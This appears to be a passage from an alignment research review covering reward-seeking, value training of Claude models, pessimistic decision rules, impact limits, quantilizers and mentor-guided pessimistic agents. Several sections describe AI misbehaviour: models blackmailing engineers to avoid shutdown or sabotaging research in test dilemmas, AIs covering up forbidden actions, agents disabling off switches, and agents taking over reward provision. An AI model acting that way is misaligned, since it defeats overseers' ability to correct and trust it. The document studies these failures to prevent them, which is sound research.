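where k is a constant that depends on the training recipe, and g measures how much better attempts with the behaviour score than attempts without it. The developers estimated k from a single run and found that the equation predicted changes better than the behaviour's initial frequency did alone. If g stays the same, a behaviour takes about seven times as long to grow from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. A test early in training could therefore find almost no sign of a behaviour that later becomes common.

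These arguments are compatible with the result on mazes because the rival goals are different. "Go to the corner" fails as soon as the cheese moves, so training in varied environments discourages it. Reward-seeking never fails in this way. But doing what the user intended also works in every environment, so variety should favor it over narrow tricks too. The choice between these two general strategies depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader is wrong. When the grader is right, both earn the same, and g is roughly zero. The reward-seeking model earns more when the grader can be fooled, and less if it misjudges what the grader wants.

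On this reading, adding environments does little against reward-seeking if the new graders are as easy to fool as the old ones. If 5% of environments have easily fooled graders, doubling the number of environments leaves that share unchanged, while repairing most of those graders reduces the advantage of reward-seeking. A direct test would vary the number of environments, hold the amount of training and the share of faulty graders fixed, and measure the gap in the grader's favour. The framework predicts that the gap would grow with the number of environments. If it did not, faulty graders would be the more likely cause of the trend in o3.

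A model might also learn general goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task, and that their risks differ. A test designed around graders could miss some of these motives.

### Teaching a model why

Developers also train language models directly on examples of good conduct, and these examples can be just as ambiguous as rewards. A model trained to refuse to blackmail people may have learned to act ethically, or only to recognise that kind of scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's Claude models so that good behaviour would carry over to new situations.

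Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, it can blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers then trained the model further on different sets of examples.

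| Examples used in training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows show the same good actions, so the difference comes from the quality of the explanations. The advice in the last row was even more effective for its size, although the AI was only advising a person who faced the dilemma. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The quality of the advice mattered too, since misbehaviour was 19% without the rewriting.

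The training on advice also gave the best results on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests could reduce misbehaviour on the tests without improving behaviour on the audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Such narrow training can leave developers worse informed, because the model passes the tests while most of the problem remains.

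Kutasov and colleagues think that when training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. The researchers therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none written to resemble the tests. Training on the largest set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

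In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that such background matters. They trained two models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The two models could still end up with different values. The examples alone did not determine what the models learned, just as the coin's position did not determine what the agent in CoinRun learned.

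Variety also helped here. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, gave the model a list of software tools and made the background instructions more varied. Behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster, even though the tools were never useful for the request. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education. The resulting models improved on over 80% of the more than 50 benchmarks tested.

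Such gains are less certain to last through later training for ability. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of the constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the frequency of such behaviours can change dramatically during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it.

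Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal workings of the same company's models, gave a less hopeful account of them in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

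Both accounts report that training can fix a model's behaviour in one situation and leave it unchanged in others. They differ on how far the better methods have solved this problem. *Teaching Claude Why* measured success on a limited set of fictional tests and audits, mostly with older and smaller models, while Lindsey described problems that remained after Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's experiments are therefore good evidence that some kinds of value training generalise much better than others, but weak evidence that the best kind generalises far enough.

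The reasons in those experiments were also explanations written for a user, and the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning in the training data. The large drop in misbehaviour suggests that learning to give such reasons affects what a model does, but a model can give a good reason while acting on a different one. Checking which reason a model acted on is becoming harder, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

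## Acting on the worst plausible interpretation of an objective

An agent that could read its instructions in several ways still has to act. One option is to judge each policy by its worst result across the readings. This rule, known as maximin, picks the policy π for which

min E[v | π], taken over all v in V

is highest. V is the set of candidate objectives, and E[v | π] is the score that π can expect under objective v. The agent needs a list of candidates but no probabilities for them. Inverse reward design uses a planner of this kind, and the same rule can also range over models of the world.

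### Three plans for a messy room

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clean the room. They may want it to get rid of the clutter, or to tidy up without losing anything.

| Plan | "Get rid of the clutter" | "Tidy up but keep everything" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean with care | 6 | 5 |
| Clear everything out | 10 | −20 |

If the robot thinks the first reading is 90% likely, clearing everything out scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and cleaning with care scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. A robot that maximises the average score will therefore throw out the person's belongings, as it will whenever it is more than about 86% sure of the first reading. A maximin robot compares the options' worst scores, which are 0, 5 and −20, and cleans with care because 5 is the highest.

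A third possible reading is that the person was talking to someone else and wants the robot to stay out of the room. On this reading, doing nothing scores 0 and the other two plans score −1 each. The worst scores become 0, −1 and −20, so the maximin robot does nothing. It would still do nothing if the other two plans lost only a hundredth of a point on this reading, or if the reading were very unlikely but still on the list. The cleaning robot at the door was paralysed in the same way when one of its candidate objectives penalised any movement.

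The robot can instead work out its regret under each reading and be pessimistic about that.

| Plan | Regret: clutter | Regret: tidy | Regret: stay out | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean with care | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Clear everything out | 0 | 25 | 1 | 25 |

A robot that minimises its largest regret cleans carefully. Under this rule, doing nothing is also a risk, because the robot might forgo 10 points to avoid losing 1.

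The regret robot has a weaker guarantee than the maximin robot, which does at least as well as doing nothing under every interpretation of the objective. The regret robot may enter a room where nobody wants it. That seems acceptable for a loss of 1, but much less so if the loss stands for something people would never agree to risk.

Minimizing the largest regret can also lead an agent to do nothing because of an option it would never take. Suppose the robot could bolt the door, which scores 15 if the person wants the robot kept out and −30 on the other two readings. The robot won't choose this, because its largest regret would be 40. But adding the option raises the best score on the "stay out" reading from 0 to 15. Doing nothing now has a largest regret of 15, compared with 16 for cleaning with care, so the robot does nothing.

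### Scale and zero point

As in inverse reward design, a pessimistic robot's behavior can change if we add a constant to every score under one interpretation of the objective or multiply those scores by a positive number.

| Scores on the "stay out" reading | Maximin picks | Smallest largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, −1, −1 | Do nothing | Clean with care |
| 6, 5, 5 (6 added) | Clean with care | Clean with care |
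| 0, −20, −20 (multiplied by 20) | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Regret depends on scale but not on the zero point, because the added constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Maximin depends on both. Scale doesn't affect maximin's choice in this example, but it would if several plans had worst scores above zero.

More data about people's behaviour won't determine how a point of reward under one interpretation compares with a point under another, since shifting or rescaling a reward function never changes behaviour. Somebody has to decide how to compare them.

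### Scoring the status quo as zero

A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, proposes that every candidate objective give a score of 0 to what the AI expects to happen if it shuts down immediately. A maximin agent will then act only if its plan has an expected score of at least 0 under every candidate, so it does no expected harm by the standards of any objective in the set. But if the set contains an objective and its exact opposite, any plan that raises one score lowers the other, and the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down.

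The guarantee is about expected scores, so it holds only relative to what the AI knows. Suppose a robot is equally likely to go to either of two flats. In the first it plans to throw out old papers, which scores 10 if the tenant wants less clutter and −8 if the tenant wants to keep everything. In the second it plans to hoard, which reverses those scores. Before the robot knows which flat it will get, the plan averages 1 on both readings and passes the test. Once it arrives at either flat, the plan scores −8 on one of them. According to the post, the AI should therefore have all the information its designers have, although nobody could write all of it down. Predicting the status quo is also hard, because the AI would have to estimate, for example, the chance that people will build a safe AI without its help.

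An agent that uses maximin can still learn. The post's example has two candidate objectives and three outcomes. One outcome scores 5 under the first objective and 0 under the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 3 under both. With no evidence, maximin picks the compromise. Suppose the agent will first see a clue that points to the right objective 75% of the time. Following the clue has an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever objective is right, which beats 3. Any clue that is right more than 60% of the time is worth following.

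The pessimistic hotel assistant in the off-switch example refused to ask Alice anything, but it assumed the worst about her mistakes as well as her wishes. This agent averages over mistakes in the clue and assumes the worst only about the objective. That seems better if the agent knows how often its clues are wrong.

The two parts of the proposal conflict because giving the AI more knowledge at the start strengthens the guarantee but, under the post's formula, reduces how much the AI can learn about the objective from later observations. The post gives no solution that preserves the guarantee.

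It also suggests a way out of paralysis, which is to choose the policy that maximises

ε E[u | π] + min E[v | π]

where u is the objective the designers think most likely and ε is a small weight. In the messy room, let u be the "clutter" reading. Cleaning with care then scores 6ε − 1, so the robot cleans once ε exceeds 1/6. It won't clear everything out unless ε exceeds 4.75. The weight ε limits how much harm the agent will accept under any candidate, but someone has to choose it, and the choice depends on scale again. There is a further danger if the agent discovers halfway through that u is wrong. It may not stop. It may instead try to repair whatever damage it has done under the other objectives, when its designers would much rather it shut down.

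### Mistaken, missing and demanding objectives

Commenters on the post raised two problems. The first is that if the set contains a mistaken objective, and people later notice the mistake and plan to build a new AI without it, the old AI may try to stop them because the new AI would lower the score under the mistaken objective. The reply is that people building a new AI is part of the status quo, which already scores 0. The old AI therefore can't push the score under the new AI's objective below 0, as long as that objective is also in the set.

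That proviso is the weak point, because the guarantee covers only the candidates on the list, and the values most in need of protection are probably the ones nobody thought to include. Adding more candidates reduces this danger but makes paralysis more likely, since each new candidate can lower a plan's worst score but never raise it. I expect designers to notice paralysis much sooner than a missing value, because an idle robot is obvious straight away.

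The second problem is that an objective that is hard to satisfy can take up most of the AI's effort. Suppose the AI has ten hours, and each hour can add either 1 point to one objective or 0.1 to another. Maximin evens out the two scores, so the AI spends about nine hours on the harder objective and both scores end up near 0.9. An even split of the time would have scored 5 and 0.5. Setting the status quo to zero stops an objective from dominating because its scores start low, but an objective whose scores rise slowly can still dominate. One commenter suggested a rule that is close to a plain sum at first and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow.

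### Every reinterpretation of a target

The list of candidate interpretations could grow very long under some proposals. Jozdien (2024), in *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, imagines meeting an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful answer has to address the concern behind the question, since "soul" may not refer to anything real. An AI could face the same difficulty if engineers point it at its current concept of human values. That concept may be fuzzy, and the AI could sharpen it in several different ways as it learns more.

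A commenter asked whether the AI could apply maximin to "all possible reinterpretations of alignment target X". Another suggested maximising the sum of the logarithms of the scores instead. Maximin compares only the worst scores, so it ranks a plan that scores 2 and 9 on two readings equally with one that scores 2 and 3. The sum of logarithms ranks the first plan higher because a gain on any reading counts, though it counts for less the higher the score already is.

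Logarithms also remove the dependence on scale, because multiplying all the scores on one reading by 20 adds the same amount, log 20, to every plan's total. The choice of zero point still matters, unlike with regret, which depends on scale but not on the zero point. The method also needs every score to be above zero. With the status quo at zero, cleaning with care scores −1 on the "stay out" reading, and −1 has no logarithm, so this rule doesn't prevent paralysis.

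The commenter who suggested logarithms doubted that either method was practical, because the number of possible interpretations would explode. A reply pointed out that the number of possible plans also grows exponentially, and planning agents cope with that. The reply seems fair as far as computation goes. The bigger obstacle is that some possible interpretations would make any action at all a mistake. The AI therefore needs a standard of plausibility for excluding interpretations, and that standard would determine much of what maximin was supposed to determine.

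### Softening the minimum

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested a compromise between maximin and a plain sum. Their most successful function transforms each score x before adding the results:

- a gain counts as ln(x + 1), so each extra point adds less than the last;
- a loss counts as 1 − exp(−x), so each extra point lost hurts more.

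A score of 0 stays at 0, so the agent can compare every plan with doing nothing. In the messy room, cleaning with care scores ln 7 + ln 6 + (1 − e) ≈ 2.0, while clearing everything out scores about −485 million because of the 20-point loss. The robot therefore cleans with care, despite the "stay out" reading. If the scores on that reading double, cleaning with care drops to about −2.7 and the robot does nothing.

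The experiments show a similar sensitivity. The agents worked in small grid worlds, with one objective for doing the task and another for avoiding harm. In one world, the agent delivers bottles and may drop and break some. In another, it has to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. Smith and colleagues compared their function with a plain sum and with an older method that first brings the harm score up to a threshold and then pursues the task. The table gives average overall scores during training.

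| Test | Harm scores multiplied by | Soft maximin | Plain sum | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottles | 1 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Bottles | 10 | 4.44 | 5.61 | −0.22 |
| Bottles | 100 | −3.49 | 6.05 | −0.48 |
| Box | 1 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.76 |
| Box | 10 | 10.92 | −14.95 | 10.72 |
| Box | 100 | 3.76 | 10.86 | 10.49 |

When both use their best scale in each test, the plain sum does almost as well as soft maximin. Much of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how well the scale suits them. After training, the best of the new functions performed about as well as the threshold method.

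### Pessimism about a reward model

Developers of language models usually have one learned reward model instead of a list of plausible interpretations of the objective. They can still be pessimistic by treating each reward score as the middle of a range and using the lowest value in that range.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. As N grows, the batch contains more unusual responses, and the reward model is more likely to overrate one of them. Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. This network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward.

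They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model wrote 512 responses to each question.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

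On GSM8K, the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% with a smaller batch, so the penalty did more than reverse the drop in accuracy from extra sampling. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best. The second network was trained only on GSM8K responses, so its success on the harder tests is encouraging, but it also shows how little the reward model contributed there.

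The penalty doesn't measure correctness directly. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format. The penalty could lower the rank of a correct but unusual answer in the same way. The method also worked slightly worse when the second network predicted the reward model too well, because its errors were then small even on unusual responses. Paralysis can't occur here because the selector must always return one of the responses.

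Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. An action's score is

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is its average estimated value, σ_m measures how much several value estimates disagree, σ_h measures how much human raters disagree, and λ, α and β are weights. With λ = 2 and the other weights at 0.5, an action worth 8 with disagreements of 1 and 3 scores 8/5 = 1.6. A safer action worth 3, with disagreements of 0.1 each, scores 3/1.2 = 2.5 and wins.

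Dividing brings back the zero-point problem, because greater uncertainty raises the score of a negative value. If the two values were −8 and −3, the scores would be −1.6 and −2.5, and the agent would prefer the larger, more uncertain loss. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score cover only positive values.

In a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a tempting reward but did harm, the cautious agent visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the standard agent's roughly 4,290. Its average observed reward was 1.23, against about 166 for the standard agent. Singha calls the lower reward intentional, because most of the standard agent's reward came from traps. In another grid experiment, the cautious agent's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent. It did much less harm, but the figures are little evidence that it did the task well. The paper also reports a gap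 of 3.2 between the cautious agent's observed and true returns, although the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

The method assumes that uncertainty is high wherever the reward is badly wrong. Singha's three raters were simulated, and one of them gave erratic ratings only in the traps, so the disagreement the method needs was built into the test. Real raters can agree and be wrong. If every user approves of the assistant that steals restaurant tables, σ_h is zero and the agent applies no discount.

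### Worst-case value against worst-case regret

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the two kinds of pessimism. For each prompt, a hypothetical adversary can change the reward model's scores for the possible responses by a total of at most δ.

Suppose three responses have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. If the language model always gives the first response, the adversary lowers that score by 2 and the worst-case value is 1. If it gives the first two equally often, its average score is 2.5 and the adversary can lower this by only 1, so the worst-case value is 1.5. This even split gives the highest possible worst-case value.

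When the objective is regret, the adversary does the most damage by raising the score of a response that the model gives too rarely. If the model gives each response half the time, the adversary raises the first response's score to 5. The model then averages 3.5, a regret of 1.5. The best policy gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. Raising either score by 2 then causes a regret of 0.75. The regret rule still hedges, but it gives more probability to the response that the reward model scores higher.

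Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule does at least as well as the worst-case value rule whenever the reward model ranks responses correctly, even if the sizes of its scores are wrong. But when an agent exploits the reward model, it has usually found a response that the reward model ranks too high, so the result doesn't apply.

During training, their method adds a reward bonus for responses that the imagined adversary might favour. The adversary's budget grows as the language model drifts away from its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on one reward model and measured its improvement with a stronger reward model not used in training.

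| Method | Highest improvement by the stronger reward model |
| --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard training method | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Optimizing for worst-case value did worse than making no allowance for error. This is the clearest experimental evidence here that the choice between value and regret affects whether a pessimistic agent works. The case for regret over ordinary training is weaker, since the simpler version fell short of both standard methods. The stronger reward model also only stands in for people, and the researchers used it to tune the method's settings. A developer with no better measure than the training reward model would have to choose δ some other way.

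### Limiting impact, optimisation or ambition

Other designs try to prevent harm without listing what people might want. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review proposals that give an AI a reason not to change the world drastically in pursuit of its goal. One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals:

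R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could earn under another reward function i after either taking action a or doing nothing for one step. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, changes many of these totals.

The other reward functions don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one grid world five were enough to stop the agent from wedging the crate. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent about to be shut down would gain ability by escaping. The basic version of the agent still disabled its off switch, because the penalty compared outcomes only one step ahead and shutdown came later. Comparing outcomes several steps ahead makes the penalty for disabling the switch much larger.

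This design can also paralyse the agent. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing under any other reward function. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. The advantage over maximin is that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, although the side effects return if λ is too low.

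A quantilizer limits optimisation instead. It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a human cleaner might follow, ranks them by the proxy reward, and picks at random from the top share q. If one cleaner in 1,000 would throw out someone's belongings, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% does so at most 1 time in 100, however highly the proxy reward scores that plan. It finishes the task as long as good human plans do, but it can't do much better than the best of them, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary plans are.

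Quantilizers are closely related to maximin. If a designer knows only that the proxy overrates ordinary plans by no more than a certain amount on average, the policy with the best worst case is a quantilizer. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the even split between the top two responses is a quantilizer if all three responses are treated as equally ordinary.

SatisfIA is a research project on agents that don't maximise anything about the state of the world. Each agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a chosen value, called its aspiration. If its model of the world is accurate, it can do this whenever the aspiration lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy could achieve.

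In the project's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, or take public transport and have a 2/3 chance of arriving before closing time. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose its aspiration is to buy three on average. It can walk and buy three, or it can take public transport and, if it arrives in time, choose between three and six with equal probability, which gives 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. Many policies meet the same aspiration, so the designer can choose among them using other criteria, such as low variability or little change to the surroundings.

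Safety depends mostly on those criteria. An agent told to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet that target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the messy room, an aspiration of 6 on the "clutter" reading allows the robot to clean with care, but also to clear everything out 60% of the time and otherwise do nothing. A preference for low variability rules out the second policy, but it would not help if clearing out someone's belongings were the most predictable way to score exactly 6.

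## Pessimism about the environment with a trusted mentor

Maximin over objectives protects only the values that someone has listed. An agent that is instead pessimistic about its environment does not need a list, because uncertainty about where rewards come from is also uncertainty about the objective.

Suppose staff in an Oxford office watch an agent's work and type its rewards into a keyboard. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes two world-models that would explain these rewards. A world-model gives the probability of every observation and reward after any sequence of actions. In one model, reward depends on how satisfied the staff are, while in the other it depends on what somebody types. Their predictions match as long as the staff type rewards that reflect their satisfaction, but differ on what would happen if the agent took over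 the keyboard.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, warn that an agent may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. An agent that averages over world-models also has a reason to test the idea. Suppose ordinary work is worth 0.6 under both models, while a takeover is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. If the keyboard model has a probability of 10%, a test that the agent can abandon when it fails gains 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on average, minus the reward lost by running it. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously never runs the test, because under the satisfaction model the test can only lose reward.

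### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn what works by trying it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. It proves that such an agent must try every computable plan again and again in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. This is because, for any number n, there is a possible world exactly like the real one except that the nth attempt at a plan brings maximum reward forever. An agent that gave up after n − 1 attempts would not act optimally in that world.

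If each attempt at a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to reach any situation where it could be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities for that to happen. The proof assumes that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever.

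The same paper presents an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor (a trusted person or policy that can choose actions for it). Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. In a small simulation where some mistakes were permanent, it outperformed both a weak mentor and agents designed to explore everything.

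A mentor who chooses actions can offer better protection than one who only blocks bad actions. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise one if an agent began it.

### The pessimistic agent

Mentee still maximises average reward when it acts for itself. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic as well. At each step, it does the following:

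1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β.
2. It gives each policy a pessimistic value, which is the lowest expected discounted reward that the policy has in any of these models.
3. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It either follows that policy or lets the mentor choose the next action.

The table adds a third, far-fetched world-model to the office example.

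| World-model | Probability | Value of ordinary work | Value of taking over the keyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward depends on what somebody types | 70% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward depends on the staff's satisfaction | 27% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reward is about to stop for good, whatever anyone does | 3% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the models scores work at 0.58 and the takeover at 0.70, so it takes over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.6 considers only the first model and also takes over the keyboard. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models and works. With β = 0.99, it considers all three, and every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then hands control to the mentor, whereas a plain maximin agent would have no basis for choosing.

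The agent also hands over to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. It samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It hands over if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the pessimistic value is 0.6, the agent hands over 15% of the time.

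Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment, that its guesses about the mentor's policy include the true one, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of the agent handing control to the mentor goes to zero. The proof does not show how long this takes.

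The agent can also surpass its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to surpass its mentor in richer environments too, arguing informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

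### Events that have never happened

The main safety theorem is that, for any event in a broad class, an agent with β close enough to 1 will probably never be the first to cause it. If the mentor never causes the event, it probably never happens. Designers don't have to define the event, but they need an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise it. In an online post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives "everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event.

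The proof uses a world-model that copies the true environment until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, the copy and the true environment make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the true environment. While the copy is among the models the agent considers, any policy that would immediately cause the event has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore picks another policy or hands over to the mentor.

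The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the copy at the start. If w is one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. A complicated event in a complicated world would have a far smaller w. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could lead for a long period first, which would make the true environment and its copies much more probable before the agent begins to act.

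A β this high also lets in many strange world-models, so the agent would often hand over to the mentor. Cohen says in the post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe, but thinks much less pessimism would be enough to stop it from taking over the keyboard. This seems right, since only the satisfaction model has to stay in the set. But that model would probably lose probability relative to the keyboard model whenever someone mistakenly typed a high reward for poor work, because such mistakes are consistent with the keyboard model.

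The theorem is also limited to actions that cause the event immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to disaster in ten years counts as an event itself, but recognising such an action may take more computation than the theorem allows.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

As a simpler precaution, developers penalise a language model during reinforcement learning for moving away from a base model that has learned to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this may not restrain a very capable agent. In a new situation, a good imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. An agent seeking reward can then choose those actions and incur only a small penalty.

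Cohen and colleagues prove that, with an ideal imitator, the agent can switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward after an unprecedented event. The penalty for switching is limited roughly by the number of bits needed to describe the event and the reward function, regardless of how careful the imitated people are. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep happening, as developers of self-driving cars have found. In a test with a language model, the base model was reluctant to rule out simple behaviours, and reinforcement learning exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

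Their remedy is to replace the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which asks for help when it is uncertain. This imitator should cause only events that the person would cause, though it may fail to cause some of them. Nobody has yet tested the remedy, because the ideal imitator takes too much computation to run.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that averages over all its world-models instead of using the worst case. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it is cautious about anything new because it could gain little and might receive −L.

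Suppose L = 99, and a novel plan is worth −99 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is (1 − p) − 99p = 1 − 100p. This beats a safe plan worth 0.9 only if p is below 0.1%.

A mentor takes over in two situations:

- If the best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 99, this happens when even the best plan has at least a 2% chance of leading to −99.
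- At random moments, a mentor takes over for a longer run of steps, so that the agent can learn good strategies it would not have tried. The chance of such a run starting is 1/∛t at step t, or 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove one theorem about performance and one about safety. The first compares the agent's expected future reward with that of its best mentor. For any ε above zero, the number of steps among the first T on which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 of the first million steps. The expected number of safety handovers is also finite, however long the agent runs.

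The constants are large, however. The theorem limits the total squared shortfall, which can never exceed T anyway. With L = 99, one term in the limit, 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), is by itself larger than T for about the first 200 trillion steps. The agent may do much better than this limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it over a realistic lifetime. Mentors would also still be choosing about 70% of the actions at step 1,000,000. With the paper's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, each random run lasts about 230 steps by then, and the average gap between runs is 100 steps.

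According to the safety theorem, the agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor has done so, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. The proof again relies on world-models that match the truth until the event and then turn bad.

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
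| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of caution | Worst case among the most probable world-models | Average over all world-models, some with rewards of −L |
| Performance | Eventually matches one mentor, at an unknown rate | Matches the best of several mentors on all but about T^(2/3) of T steps |
| Safety | Probably never the first to cause an event | Never the first to cause an event that is simple enough for the chosen L |
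| What the safety setting depends on | The event and the environment | The event only |

### What counts as new

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history so far and stops at exactly that moment. A program that stops the first time the agent emails the White House can be short, so that moment is very new. A program that stops at the 40,312th routine email has to contain that number, which makes it longer.

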